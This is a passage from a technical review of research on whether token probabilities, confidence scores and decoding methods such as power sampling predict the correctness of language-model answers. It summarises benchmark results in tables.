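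These results come from one small model, which graded its own answers. A separate grader with web search agreed with 87% of the labels. A later check of the 400 questions about recent events flagged 22 with wrong reference answers or false premises and 43 that were ambiguous, so the measured difference of 0.05 nats is approximate.

### Probability divided among phrasings

A right answer can also have a low token score because the model splits its probability among several wordings. Suppose a model is asked who became chancellor of West Germany in 1969. It gives Willy Brandt, the right answer, a total probability of 0.6, divided equally among three wordings, and gives Konrad Adenauer 0.4 in a single wording. The most probable response is then the wrong one, at 0.4, because each right response has a probability of only 0.2. Grouping samples by meaning would give Brandt a share of about 0.6.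 Vashurin and colleagues described this problem for whole responses, and it can also affect individual tokens wherever the wordings diverge.

The first token of a reasoned response is an extreme case. In mathematical solutions, this token is usually an opening such as "First", "Let" or "To", not the answer. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) studied it to find ways to make responses more varied during training.

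For each question, they found the 20 most probable first tokens, forced the model to start with one of them, let it write the rest as usual, and checked the final answer. The table shows the results for six post-trained models on GSM8K.

| Model | Probability of the top first token | Ratio to the 20th | Correct after the top token | Correct after the 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.570 | 21,000 | 75.3% | 70.4% |
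| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.739 | 6,000 | 70.8% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.653 | 51,000 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.773 | 14 million | 92.5% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.974 | 260,000 | 96.4% | 90.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.995 | 3.1 million | 96.7% | 96.6% |

Kim and No also tested three of these models on problems from the BigMath collection. Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, the most probable first token was between about a thousand and 14 million times as probable as the 20th, but correctness differed by at most 6.3 points. Most of the difference in probability therefore reflects how the model usually begins a response. With Qwen2.5-7B, for example, solutions that began with the unlikely tokens "Convert" and "Initially" reached the same correct answer as those that began with common ones.

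The choice of first token had some effect, as correctness was lower after the 20th token than after the top token in all nine combinations. A few points can matter when a model makes few mistakes. For Qwen3.6-27B, the drop from 96.4% to 90.1% nearly tripled the error rate. The 6.3-point limit also excludes the base version of Gemma 4 31B, whose correctness fell from 70.0% after the top token to 55.3% after the 20th. A base model has had no instruction tuning, so an unusual opening may more often lead it away from solving the problem.

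This experiment keeps the question fixed and changes the opening. It shows that a less probable opening does little harm to a solution, but it doesn't test whether questions with more predictable openings are easier. It also supports the warning against using the first token's probability to measure confidence, since Gemma 4 would get an average score of 0.995 before it had started to solve the problem.

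### One-token answers without a trace

A model that answers immediately has no trace to copy its answer from, so the sum over traces in the identity connecting the two measures has a single term, for the empty trace. If its whole answer is one token a, then P(a | x) is the probability of that token.

Local and global confidence are then the same. If three options have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, about 70 of 100 samples will give the first option. This share is an estimate, with a standard error of about 0.05, of a probability the model has already calculated, so sampling adds computation and noise but no information.

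The two measures match only when sampling at T = 1 from the full distribution, with one token for each answer. At T = 0.5, the first option would appear in about 91% of samples instead of 70%. Both measures must also treat invalid responses the same way, so if agreement excludes them, the token probability must be normalised over the valid options. Even when the measures match, neither is necessarily reliable, because a model can strongly prefer a wrong option.

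*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) is a good test of token probability in this format. Four models had to answer multiple-choice questions with a single option number and no reasoning. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Kumaran converted to four options, and from science and technology subjects in MMLU-Pro, which has ten options. Kumaran measured local confidence as the probability of the chosen option, normalised over all the options and adjusted with a temperature T* fitted on separate questions to reduce expected calibration error (ECE).

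| Model | SimpleQA: accuracy | SimpleQA: AUROC | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: T* | MMLU-Pro: accuracy | MMLU-Pro: AUROC | MMLU-Pro: ECE | MMLU-Pro: T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.8% | 0.623 | 0.041 | 5.1 | 29.2% | 0.671 | 0.058 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.8% | 0.660 | 0.026 | 7.8 | 49.4% | 0.800 | 0.071 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 0.742 | 0.019 | 4.1 | 31.6% | 0.728 | 0.046 | 5.3 |
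| Qwen3-235B | 65.1% | 0.734 | 0.055 | 3.4 | 43.5% | 0.714 | 0.064 | 3.8 |

Token probability tracked correctness here, and it separated right answers from wrong ones better than the models' stated confidence did in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Stated confidence had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.68.

The low calibration errors depend on the temperature adjustment, though. The fitted temperatures of 3.4 to 7.8 are far above 1, so the original probabilities were much too concentrated. With two options, T* = 5 turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.71. The adjusted probability is the share of samples the chosen option would get if one sampled only from the options at temperature T*. Token probability and modal share coincide when there is no reasoning trace, so the modal share at T = 1 would have been just as overconfident as the original token probability.

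These results also qualify the conclusion of Müller and colleagues that recalibration cannot fix label probabilities once they are all close to 1. With T* = 5 and two options, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 become 0.71 and 0.86. If answers at 0.9999 are right more often than answers at 0.99, the original probabilities already contained information about correctness, and recalibration makes it easier to see. Recalibration fails when the small differences are unrelated to correctness, or when the recorded probabilities have too few digits to preserve them.

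### What changes when the model reasons first

Kumaran also tested Qwen3-235B with its reasoning mode on, and the AUROC of its token score fell from 0.73 to 0.56 on SimpleQA and from 0.71 to 0.54 on MMLU-Pro. Because the model is the same with reasoning on and off, the drop is evidence that a reasoning trace can remove much of the token distribution's information about whether the answer is right.

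The comparison has limits. Final-answer probabilities are often too close to 1 after a long trace, so Kumaran cut each trace off at 95% of its length, asked for the current answer, and read the probability of the option the model chose at the end of the full trace. These scores are not the probabilities of the final answer tokens. The reasoning runs also used a sampling temperature of 0.8 instead of greedy decoding, and reasoning may change which questions the model gets wrong.

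Token scores were still useful in at least one reasoning model, Gemini 3 Flash. Its AUROCs at the same 95% point were 0.69 on SimpleQA and 0.74 on MMLU-Pro, similar to those of models without a trace. The model may still have been somewhat uncertain about its answer at that stage, or it may have been less certain after traces that contained mistakes. The AUROCs cannot distinguish these explanations.

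Kumaran measured saturation, the degree to which probability had concentrated on one option, for Gemini on SuperGPQA, a harder set with up to ten options per question. Saturation jumped from about 9% when the trace was 95% complete to 71% after it ended, while the AUROC rose only from about 0.52 to 0.58. Before the trace reached a conclusion, the option probabilities barely predicted whether the eventual answer would be right, and afterwards they were much more concentrated but only slightly more predictive.

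## Token scores averaged over a whole response

Once the reasoning trace has settled the answer, the answer token's score gives little evidence of whether the answer is right. The other tokens might give more, so many methods average a token score over the whole response. They use the average to choose between responses, weight them in a vote or reward the model during training. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how well such averages predict correctness.

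They compared scores with an answer key because the success of a method that uses a score can be a misleading measure of the score itself. Suppose four of five responses give the same wrong answer with a score of 1 each, and the fifth gives the right answer with a score of 2. The score ranks the right response above all the wrong ones, but a vote weighted by it still returns the wrong answer, by 4 to 2.

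### Four ways to score a token

At each position in a response, let p₀ ≥ p₁ ≥ … ≥ p₁₉ be the probabilities of the 20 most probable tokens. The team calculated four scores from them:

- Maximum log-probability is log p₀.
- Negative entropy is Σ pⱼ log pⱼ.
- Self-certainty is −(1/20) Σ log pⱼ.
- The logit gap is log p₀ − log p₁₉. (Logits are the raw numbers a model converts into probabilities, and a difference in logits equals a difference in log-probabilities.)

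All four scores tend to be higher when the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. Maximum log-probability is the closest to local confidence, although the model doesn't always sample the most probable token.

The table gives the scores for two invented positions. The top token has a probability of 0.99 at both. At the first, the other 19 tokens share the remaining 0.01 equally. At the second, one token has almost all of it, and the other 18 have a probability of 10⁻⁸ each.

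| Score | Remainder shared equally | Remainder on one token |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum log-probability | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| Negative entropy | −0.085 | −0.056 |
| Self-certainty | 7.2 | 16.8 |
| Logit gap | 7.5 | 18.4 |

Maximum log-probability and negative entropy are close to their upper limit of zero at both positions. Self-certainty and the logit gap are more than twice as high at the second position as at the first, because they depend heavily on how improbable the unlikely tokens are.

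### Finding easy questions and finding right answers

A score can predict correctness well without helping to choose between answers to the same question. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model answers two questions ten times each. It gets nine answers right on the first question, where every response scores 1, and one right on the second, where every response scores 0.

The pooled responses include ten right and ten wrong ones, which form 100 right–wrong pairs. The right response has the higher score in 81 pairs and the lower score in one. The other 18 are ties and count as half, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. These ties are all the pairs in which both responses answer the same question, so the within-question AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. The pooled AUROC is higher only because responses to the easy question have higher scores.

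Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the relationship as a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC,

where λ is the fraction of right–wrong pairs that come from the same question. In the example, λ is 0.18. It shrinks as the number of questions grows, and it is zero when a study has only one response per question. A pooled AUROC from such a study can't show whether a score contains any information about the particular response.

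Difficulty alone can produce a high pooled AUROC. Bulut found that a measure of problem difficulty that used nothing from the response being judged had an AUROC of 0.873 on 192,000 responses from DeepSeek-R1. Bulut also reconstructed a published probe, a small classifier that predicts correctness from a model's hidden states. The probe's pooled AUROC at the fourth token of the response was 0.849, but its within-question AUROC was 0.496.

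Some confidence measures still distinguish right answers from wrong ones when difficulty is held constant. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.74 when right and wrong attempts came from questions of equal measured difficulty. This comparison controls for difficulty, but the right and wrong attempts can still be at different questions.

### Results for five reasoning models

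Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and two Gemma 4 models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME (30 questions each) and GPQA Diamond. Each model answered each question 512 times at a temperature of 0.6, for a total of 660,480 responses.

For the within-question comparison, the team calculated an AUROC for each question that had both right and wrong responses, then averaged over questions. For the cross-question comparison, they used a concordance index, or C-index. For two questions on which the model's accuracy differs, this is the probability that the question with higher accuracy also has the higher mean score. Chance is 0.5 for both measures.

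Each cell in the table gives the within-question AUROC followed by the cross-question C-index, averaged over the three datasets.

| Model | Logit gap | Self-certainty | Negative entropy | Maximum log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.674 / 0.764 | 0.672 / 0.752 | 0.499 / 0.647 | 0.493 / 0.640 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.647 / 0.758 | 0.644 / 0.750 | 0.502 / 0.643 | 0.501 / 0.642 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.656 / 0.776 | 0.655 / 0.775 | 0.666 / 0.774 | 0.667 / 0.775 |
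| Gemma 4-26B | 0.568 / 0.732 | 0.573 / 0.728 | 0.482 / 0.623 | 0.471 / 0.610 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 / 0.668 | 0.529 / 0.662 | 0.510 / 0.632 | 0.508 / 0.628 |
| Average | 0.615 / 0.740 | 0.615 / 0.733 | 0.532 / 0.664 | 0.528 / 0.659 |

The cross-question figure was higher in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and score, and the 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero in 34. Within questions, maximum log-probability was near or below chance for every model except Gemma 4-E4B.

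The logit gap and self-certainty did better for most models, probably because they still vary where the top token is nearly certain. At such positions log p₀ is almost zero, so a few uncertain tokens determine most of the average log p₀. The logit gap's comparison token doesn't have to be very improbable. On a separate set of responses, the gap between the first and third most probable tokens had a within-question AUROC of 0.614, and using lower-ranked tokens raised it only to about 0.625.

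The two columns aren't directly comparable because the C-index uses a question's mean score over hundreds of responses, which averages out much of the noise, while the AUROC compares single responses. So the team also compared single responses across questions. For the logit gap, the right response had the higher score in 58.3% of same-question pairs and 80.1% of different-question pairs, counting ties as half. The different-question figure was again higher in all 60 combinations, and the interval for the difference was above zero in 47. Different-question pairs made up about 99% of all pairs, so the weak result within questions barely affects the pooled AUROC of 0.799.

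Some of the cross-question advantage comes from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, which can't enter the within-question comparison. Without them, the logit gap's C-index fell from 0.740 to 0.666, and the interval for its advantage over the within-question AUROC included zero (−0.007 to 0.112). For Gemma 4-26B, the cross-question figure fell below the within-question one. A token average is therefore most useful for telling questions a model can reliably answer from those it can't. The cross-question advantage is less certain among questions the model only sometimes gets right.

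### Token types and word endings

An average over all tokens also depends on the kind of text in the response. Zhou and colleagues sorted tokens by their characters and compared the scores. The last column gives the average maximum log-probability as a geometric mean probability.

| Token type | Mean logit gap | Typical probability of the top token |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 14.6 | 0.77 |
| Formatting and punctuation | 18.5 | 0.89 |
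| Mathematical symbols and variables | 19.6 | 0.93 |
| Digits | 23.1 | 0.98 |

The three other types scored higher than words for every model, dataset and score. Based on these means, a response of 80% words and 20% digits would have an average logit gap of about 16.3, and one of 60% words and 40% digits would have an average of about 18.0. The second response would look more certain just because it contains more digits.

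A token's position within a word also affects its probability. When a word takes two tokens, the typical probability of the top token rises from 0.80 at the first to 0.98 at the second. The second token often only completes the word's spelling, so it is easy to predict, as "Roosevelt" is after "Theodore".

Removing the predictable tokens hardly improved the scores. Keeping only the first piece of each multi-token word or number raised the average within-question AUROC by 0.001 to 0.003, depending on the score, but lowered the AUROC on GPQA. Leaving out digits raised the average by 0.005 to 0.008. One likely reason is that responses to the same question contain a similar mix of tokens, so the mix changes their scores by about the same amount.

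Giving the four token types equal weight helped more. When applied to the logit gap, it raised the cross-question C-index for all five models (from 0.767 to 0.807 for Qwen3-8B) and the within-question AUROC for four of them, by 0.01 to 0.02. Differences in token mix therefore seem to matter more when comparing responses to different questions than to the same question.

### Early and late parts of a response

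The team then averaged the logit gap over only part of each response.

| Part of the response | Within-question AUROC | Cross-question C-index |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 tokens | 0.500 | 0.723 |
| Last 1,000 tokens | 0.626 | 0.731 |
| Whole response | 0.615 | 0.740 |

Averaging over only the first 1,000 tokens worked almost as well as averaging over the whole response for ranking questions, but was useless for choosing between responses to the same question. This makes sense if a model's attempts at a question start out similar and diverge later. Ma and colleagues' running averages for right and wrong responses also overlapped at first and then separated.

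Scores from the last 1,000 tokens ranked questions by difficulty slightly better than scores from the first 1,000, but the early scores are available before the model has done much computation.

Token scores near the end of a response carried the most information about whether that particular response was right, but the signal was still weak. The best within-question average in these tests was 0.651, for the last 5% of the response. Using the last 1,000 tokens instead of the whole response raised the AUROC from 0.529 to 0.584 for GPT-OSS-20B but lowered it from 0.568 to 0.533 for Gemma 4-26B.

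The late signal doesn't come only from the answer, because removing the answer tokens from the last 1,000 tokens left the AUROC at 0.628. The answer tokens alone had an AUROC of 0.633, whereas Bahuguna found that the answer-token margin gave no detectable help within questions. Zhou and colleagues used reasoning models and compared the top token with the 20th most probable one instead of the best rival option, and two of their three datasets had numerical answers. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

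### Choosing how many responses to sample

Target-Aligned Certainty Scaling (TACS), the method Zhou and colleagues built on these results, uses early tokens to judge the question and late tokens to judge the response:

1. Generate a response and average the logit gap over its first 1,000 tokens.
2. Count the response if the average reaches a threshold, set in advance for each model on a separate mathematics dataset.
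3. Continue until 32 responses have counted, or until there are 256 responses in total.
4. Rank all the responses with a valid answer, including those below the threshold, by the average logit gap over their last 500 tokens.
5. Give the lowest-ranked response a weight of 1, the next a weight of 2, and so on, and return the answer with the largest total.

Hard questions tend to produce fewer responses that reach the threshold, so they receive more samples. The weights mainly affect close votes. If three of five responses give a wrong answer and the two right ones rank highest, the right answer wins 9 to 6. If four are wrong, the right answer loses 10 to 5 even when its response ranks first.

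The table compares TACS with simpler methods. Accuracy is averaged over the five models and three datasets, and the team simulated every method on stored responses.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens, relative to 256 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 32 responses | 78.27% | 12.5% |
| Majority vote, 256 responses | 78.71% | 100% |
| Early stopping rule with majority vote | 78.44% | 17.6% |
| TACS (early stopping rule with weighted vote) | 79.54% | 17.6% |
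| Weighted vote, 256 responses | 79.71% | 100% |
| Response with the highest self-certainty out of 256 | 73.85% | 100% |

TACS was 0.83 points more accurate than a majority vote over 256 responses and used 17.6% of the tokens. A majority vote over 32 responses, which needs no confidence score, used even fewer tokens and was only 0.44 points less accurate than the vote over 256. Compared with the 32-response vote, TACS's early stopping rule used about 40% more tokens and added 0.17 points of accuracy, while weighting the votes added another 1.10. Judging whether the stopping rule is worth the extra tokens would require comparing TACS with the same weighted vote over a fixed 32 responses.

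The benefit of weighting also depended on the model. With the early stopping rule, weighting added 2.6 points for Gemma 4-E4B and 1.4 for Qwen3-8B, whose logit gaps had within-question AUROCs of about 0.66 and 0.67. It added 0.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B and nothing for Gemma 4-26B, both of which had lower AUROCs.

The last row of the table shows the risk of relying on a token score alone. Returning the single response with the highest self-certainty was 4.86 points less accurate than a majority vote over the same responses. With 256 responses, the highest-scoring one can often be wrong even if only a small share are both wrong and scored very high.

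### Response length

A token average can also predict correctness because it is related to response length. Mallappa (2026) tested this in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The model gave 16 responses to each of 200 competition problems from MATH500 and 300 questions from GSM8K. Mallappa excluded responses that ran out of tokens before giving an answer, because those are wrong by definition.

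The main score came from DeepConf, a method that filters responses by confidence. It averages self-certainty over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and keeps the response's lowest average, because one long uncertain passage may reveal a mistake that an average over the whole response would hide.

To find out what the score adds beyond response length, Mallappa subtracted each question's average from both the score and the logarithm of length, then fitted a line to predict the score from length. The adjusted AUROC uses only the part of the score that the line did not predict. All the figures are within-question AUROCs.

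| Ranking | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest response first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window average | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest window average, adjusted for length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Ranking responses from shortest to longest did better than the confidence score on MATH500 and about as well on GSM8K. After the adjustment, the confidence score did no better than chance on either dataset.

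Taking the lowest window average makes this problem worse. A longer response has more windows, so its lowest average is usually lower, even if the model is no less confident overall. The model's confidence drifts slowly over long stretches, so the window averages vary a lot. If token scores varied independently, averaging 2,048 of them would shrink the random variation by a factor of about 45, and the effect would be small.

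Mallappa confirmed this within single responses. As the measured part of a MATH500 response grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, its lowest window average fell by 0.74. Shuffling the same token scores, which removes the slow drift, reduced the fall to 0.15.

For this reason, length affects a plain average less, but it still has some effect. Among right answers on MATH500, the correlation with length was −0.50 for the lowest window average and −0.08 for the mean over the whole response. On GSM8K, the mean also fell with length, and after adjusting for length, it too was only about as good as chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues did not adjust their within-question results for length, so some of their signal may come from length. Length could also affect comparisons between questions, since Bao and colleagues found that length tracked problem difficulty about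 as well as answer variation did.

The confidence score added nothing useful to a simple count of tokens, but the adjusted figures don't prove that confidence is unrelated to correctness. The model's confidence dropped sharply at words such as "Wait", which often mark where it rechecks its work, and recovered over about 50 tokens. Wrong responses contained slightly more of these words per thousand tokens. Rechecking may therefore both lower a response's confidence and make it longer, in which case adjusting for length removes part of a real signal.

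This evidence comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter model, and only 31 MATH500 problems and 96 GSM8K questions had both right and wrong answers. Better selection could also have helped little on MATH500, because a majority vote was right on 92.0% of the problems and at least one of the 16 responses was right on 92.5%. DeepConf's reported gains are for much larger models and harder problems, where the effect of length may differ.

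### Regenerating the end of a response

One can also test whether the model reaches the same answer when it restarts partway through a response, instead of scoring the response's tokens. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) kept the first 75% of each response's tokens, let the model write a new ending, and checked whether the answer stayed the same. They tested five reasoning models with 9 to 120 billion parameters on four sets of difficult mathematics and science questions.

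Right answers reappeared more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of hard science questions, the rates were 66.0% and 22.3%. If the score is simply whether the answer reappeared, the AUROC follows from the two rates:

AUROC = (1 + r_C − r_W) / 2,

where r_C is the rate for right answers and r_W the rate for wrong ones. Here that gives 0.72.

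The table compares within-question AUROCs on FrontierScience-Olympiad. The two token scores are self-certainty averaged over the whole response and over its final part.

| Model | Answer reappears | Self-certainty, whole response | Self-certainty, final part | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.719 | 0.570 | 0.565 | 0.568 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.707 | 0.545 | 0.583 | 0.587 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 0.631 | 0.496 | 0.508 | 0.493 |
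| Nemotron2-9B | 0.537 | 0.458 | 0.494 | 0.620 |
| Ministral3-14B | 0.652 | 0.318 | 0.349 | 0.469 |

On these hard questions, the token scores were mostly close to chance. For Ministral3-14B they were well below chance, so wrong responses usually had higher token confidence than right ones. The same reversal appeared on all three mathematics sets, so giving more weight to this model's more confident responses would favour its errors. Token scores did better in some other cases, such as GPT-OSS-120B on the 2025 AIME, where self-certainty over the final part had an AUROC of 0.703, compared with 0.669 for regeneration. Overall, regeneration was the best predictor in 15 of the 20 combinations.

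Part of its advantage comes from measuring agreement. If the model started again from the question instead of the cut-off response, it would repeat an answer with that answer's overall probability. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.5 and five wrong answers have 0.1 each. The right answer would reappear 50% of the time and each wrong one 10%, which already gives an AUROC of 0.70. A majority vote uses the same information, so the comparison with token scores doesn't show how much the retained part of the response contributes.

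The voting results are a better test. Iwase and colleagues gave more weight to answers that reappeared. If every new ending were an independent attempt from the start, the weighting would still favour the most common answer, and with enough samples the weighted vote would pick the same winner as an ordinary one. Any lasting gain must therefore come from the retained text. With Ministral3-14B and a budget of five million tokens per question, the best version of the weighted vote reached 17.3% on FrontierScience-Olympiad (an ordinary majority vote levelled off at 14.2%), 61.6% on the 2025 AIME (57.6%) and 74.0% on the Brumo 2025 mathematics competition (69.8%). These gains are small, only about one question on the AIME, but they appear on all three tests.

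For other models, the weighted vote mainly saved tokens. Across all 20 combinations, a majority vote needed a median of 4.6 times as many tokens as the weighted vote to approach the accuracy at which the majority vote levels off. The weighted vote offered little or no benefit where a single response was nearly as accurate as a vote. The method also requires a trace that the user can cut and continue, which many commercial models don't provide.

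## Whether more probable responses are more accurate

Besides averaging token scores, one can judge a whole response by its sequence log-probability. Many decoding methods are designed to raise it, which makes sense only if more probable responses are more often right. Zenn and Geiping tested whether they are, using eight decoding methods and up to 500 prompts from each of six benchmarks: MATH500, GPQA, HumanEval (programming tasks), MedQA (medical exam questions), three MMLU subjects, and IFEval, which checks whether responses follow instructions about their form.

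The paper gives the number of models as 12 in one place and 14 in another. It lists 14: base and post-trained versions of four Qwen3 sizes (0.6 to 8 billion parameters), two Qwen2.5 models and Olmo3-7B.

### Decoding methods that favour probable text

Four of the methods change how the model picks each token, and the other four try to find or favour probable whole responses.

| Method | How it works | Acts on |
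|---|---|---|
| Low-temperature sampling | Sharpens each next-token distribution before drawing from it | Single tokens |
| Top-k sampling | Draws from the k most probable tokens | Single tokens |
| Top-p sampling | Draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to p | Single tokens |
| ε-sampling | Draws from the tokens with a probability above ε | Single tokens |
| Beam search | Extends several partial responses and keeps the best at each step | Whole responses |
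| Best-of-N | Samples N responses and returns the most probable | Whole responses |
| Scalable power sampling | Approximates power sampling by drawing blocks of tokens and estimating how probable their continuations are | Whole responses |
| Power-SMC | Approximates power sampling with a population of partial responses, copying some and dropping others | Whole responses |

Power sampling, which *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proposed for language models, draws a response s to a prompt x with a probability proportional to

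p(s | x)^α, with α > 1.

At α = 4, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Exact power sampling requires summing over every possible response, so practical methods approximate it.

Low-temperature sampling applies the same exponent to each token separately, which can make the most probable complete response less likely to be returned. In the earlier example of greedy decoding, a response could begin with A (probability 0.6), which had two equally likely continuations, or with B (0.4), which had one. The B response is the most probable, and ordinary sampling returns it 40% of the time, compared with 30% for each A response. At a temperature of 0.25, which corresponds to α = 4, low-temperature sampling returns the B response only 16% of the time, because it raises the probability of the more likely first token, A, regardless of what follows. Power sampling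 returns the B response 61% of the time, because it applies the exponent to the probability of the complete response.

Zenn and Geiping also derive how any property of a response changes as α increases. Let c be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. Then the expected accuracy on a prompt changes at the rate

Cov(c, log p(s | x)),

where the covariance is over responses to that prompt at the current α. Increasing α therefore helps only if right responses to a prompt tend to be more probable than wrong ones. If B is the only right response in the example, power sampling raises accuracy from 40% to 61%. If both A responses are right and B is wrong, it lowers accuracy from 60% to 39%. Whether responses to one prompt are more probable than responses to another makes no difference.

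### Across questions in a dataset

Zenn and Geiping first compared responses to different questions, holding the model, dataset and decoding method fixed. They sorted the responses by log-probability into ten equal bins and calculated the Pearson correlation between the bins' average log-probability and their accuracy. Binning makes a correlation look stronger than it is for single responses, but Spearman correlations without binning followed the same pattern, though they were weaker.

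For Qwen3-8B-Base with scalable power sampling, the binned correlation was nearly perfect on MATH500. It was weaker but still positive on GPQA, HumanEval, MedQA and MMLU, and negative on IFEval. The decoding method mattered little, except for beam search. Post-trained models had mostly positive correlations, including small ones on IFEval, where base models had negative and often large correlations.

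Zenn and Geiping suggest that base models may have been trained on too few examples of instruction-following, or may be poor at distinguishing probable text that follows the prompt's formatting rules from probable text that breaks them. For example, if a prompt forbids commas, a base model may assign a higher probability to ordinary prose with commas than to the comma-free prose the user asked for.

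Response length could explain some of the positive correlations, because longer responses have lower total log-probabilities and hard problems often need longer solutions. But Zenn and Geiping found that dividing by length hardly changed the Spearman correlations, which suggests that they aren't just due to shorter responses having higher totals. Length could still contribute, since Mallappa found that even a per-token average can fall as responses get longer.

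### Across responses to one prompt

To compare responses to the same question, Zenn and Geiping used 32 responses to each prompt, sampled at a temperature of 0.25, and calculated the rank correlation between log-probability and correctness for each prompt. The correlations were spread evenly around zero, and MATH500 was the only dataset with a positive average.

Much of this spread could be chance. With 32 responses, the standard error of a rank correlation is about 0.18 if log-probability and correctness are unrelated, so values of 0.3 and −0.3 would not be unusual. The averages over hundreds of prompts are better evidence, and they show little overall relationship outside mathematics. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that average maximum log-probability was barely better than chance at separating correct from incorrect responses to the same question.

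Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) found a slightly stronger signal in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*. They tested nine instruction-tuned models with 2 to 123 billion parameters and sampled 30 responses per question. When they paired right and wrong responses to the same question, the right one had the higher geometric mean token probability in 59.0% of pairs. Two of their four datasets were mathematical, which may partly explain the difference.

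Zenn and Geiping's correlations also tended to be more positive on prompts where more of the 32 responses were right, although they varied widely at every level of accuracy.

### Why the link grows with accuracy

The correlation might depend on accuracy, as it does when a model has only two possible answers, each one token long. If the right answer has a probability of 0.8, the model is right 80% of the time and its right responses are more probable than its wrong ones, so the correlation is positive. This holds whenever accuracy is above one half. Below one half, the wrong answer is more probable and the correlation is negative. The rule holds less strictly for long responses, because each answer can be worded in many ways, but it could explain why positive and negative correlations cancel out across prompts.

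Something similar can happen across questions. When a model is usually right, its most probable responses are mostly correct, and the less probable ones often come from questions that are hard for it. More of the probable responses are mistakes when the model is usually wrong.

Zenn and Geiping found this trend across their combinations of model, dataset and method. The correlation between a combination's accuracy and its within-dataset correlation was 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. However, the results clustered by dataset, and many came from the same models and questions. There were only six datasets, so a difference other than accuracy between, say, mathematics and instruction-following might explain much of the trend.

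*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* tested 15 chat models on multiple-choice questions. The probability of the chosen answer predicted correctness better in the more accurate models. This independently supports the general trend but not the size of Zenn and Geiping's coefficients, because the study measured the probability of the answer instead of the whole response.

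The trend matters for methods that train a model on its own most probable responses without checking whether they are right. Zenn and Geiping fine-tuned Qwen3 base models on responses to half of the questions in each dataset and tested them on the other half. Training on power samples often improved accuracy on MATH500, but results on other datasets were mixed. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) similarly found that rewarding a model for its own confidence works when that confidence initially matches correctness and fails badly when it doesn't.

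### Across settings of one method

Decoding methods have adjustable settings, such as the temperature or the number of responses in best-of-N. Zenn and Geiping compared the most extreme settings they tried for each method, such as best-of-8 and best-of-32, to check whether log-probability and accuracy moved in the same direction.

Response probability and accuracy moved in the same direction about as often as in opposite directions, with no consistent pattern across models and datasets. Choosing a setting because it produces more probable responses therefore doesn't replace testing its accuracy on the task.

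The comparison is coarse, though, because it counts only the direction of each change, not whether the change is larger than expected by chance. With 500 questions and 50% accuracy, the standard error of a single accuracy figure is about 2.2 points. Increases and decreases would also be about equally common if a setting barely affected accuracy. The result is good evidence against a reliable benefit, but weaker evidence that raising log-probability often harms accuracy.

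### Across methods

Zenn and Geiping used low-temperature sampling (temperature 0.25) as the baseline and gave every other method its most accurate setting on each dataset. This favoured the other methods, since a user wouldn't know the best setting in advance. Even so, none of them reliably beat the baseline across datasets.

Power sampling reliably produced more probable responses. These were often more accurate on MATH500, but the results on the other datasets were mixed. Methods that act on single tokens often produced responses that were less probable than the baseline's but more accurate.

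Beam search usually did worse, but this isn't a fair test of the most probable response. The implementation divided scores by length and produced very long responses, whose total log-probabilities were lower than the baseline's. In their conference abstract, Zenn and Geiping describe power sampling's responses as often both more probable and more correct, while beam search and best-of-N often find responses that are more probable but less correct. The full paper's results don't support such a clear contrast, because best-of-N and power sampling didn't differ consistently in accuracy.

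*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) reports the accuracy of several of these methods. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH500 and GPQA Diamond, with α = 4 for the power methods and a temperature of 0.25 for low-temperature sampling.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B base: MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B base: GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: GPQA | Phi-3.5-mini: MATH500 | Phi-3.5-mini: GPQA |
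|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline decoding | 39.0 | 28.6 | 73.1 | 35.9 | 38.9 | 29.1 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 31.4 | 75.4 | 35.1 | 41.7 | 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 31.9 | 76.9 | 35.8 | 46.6 | 28.0 |
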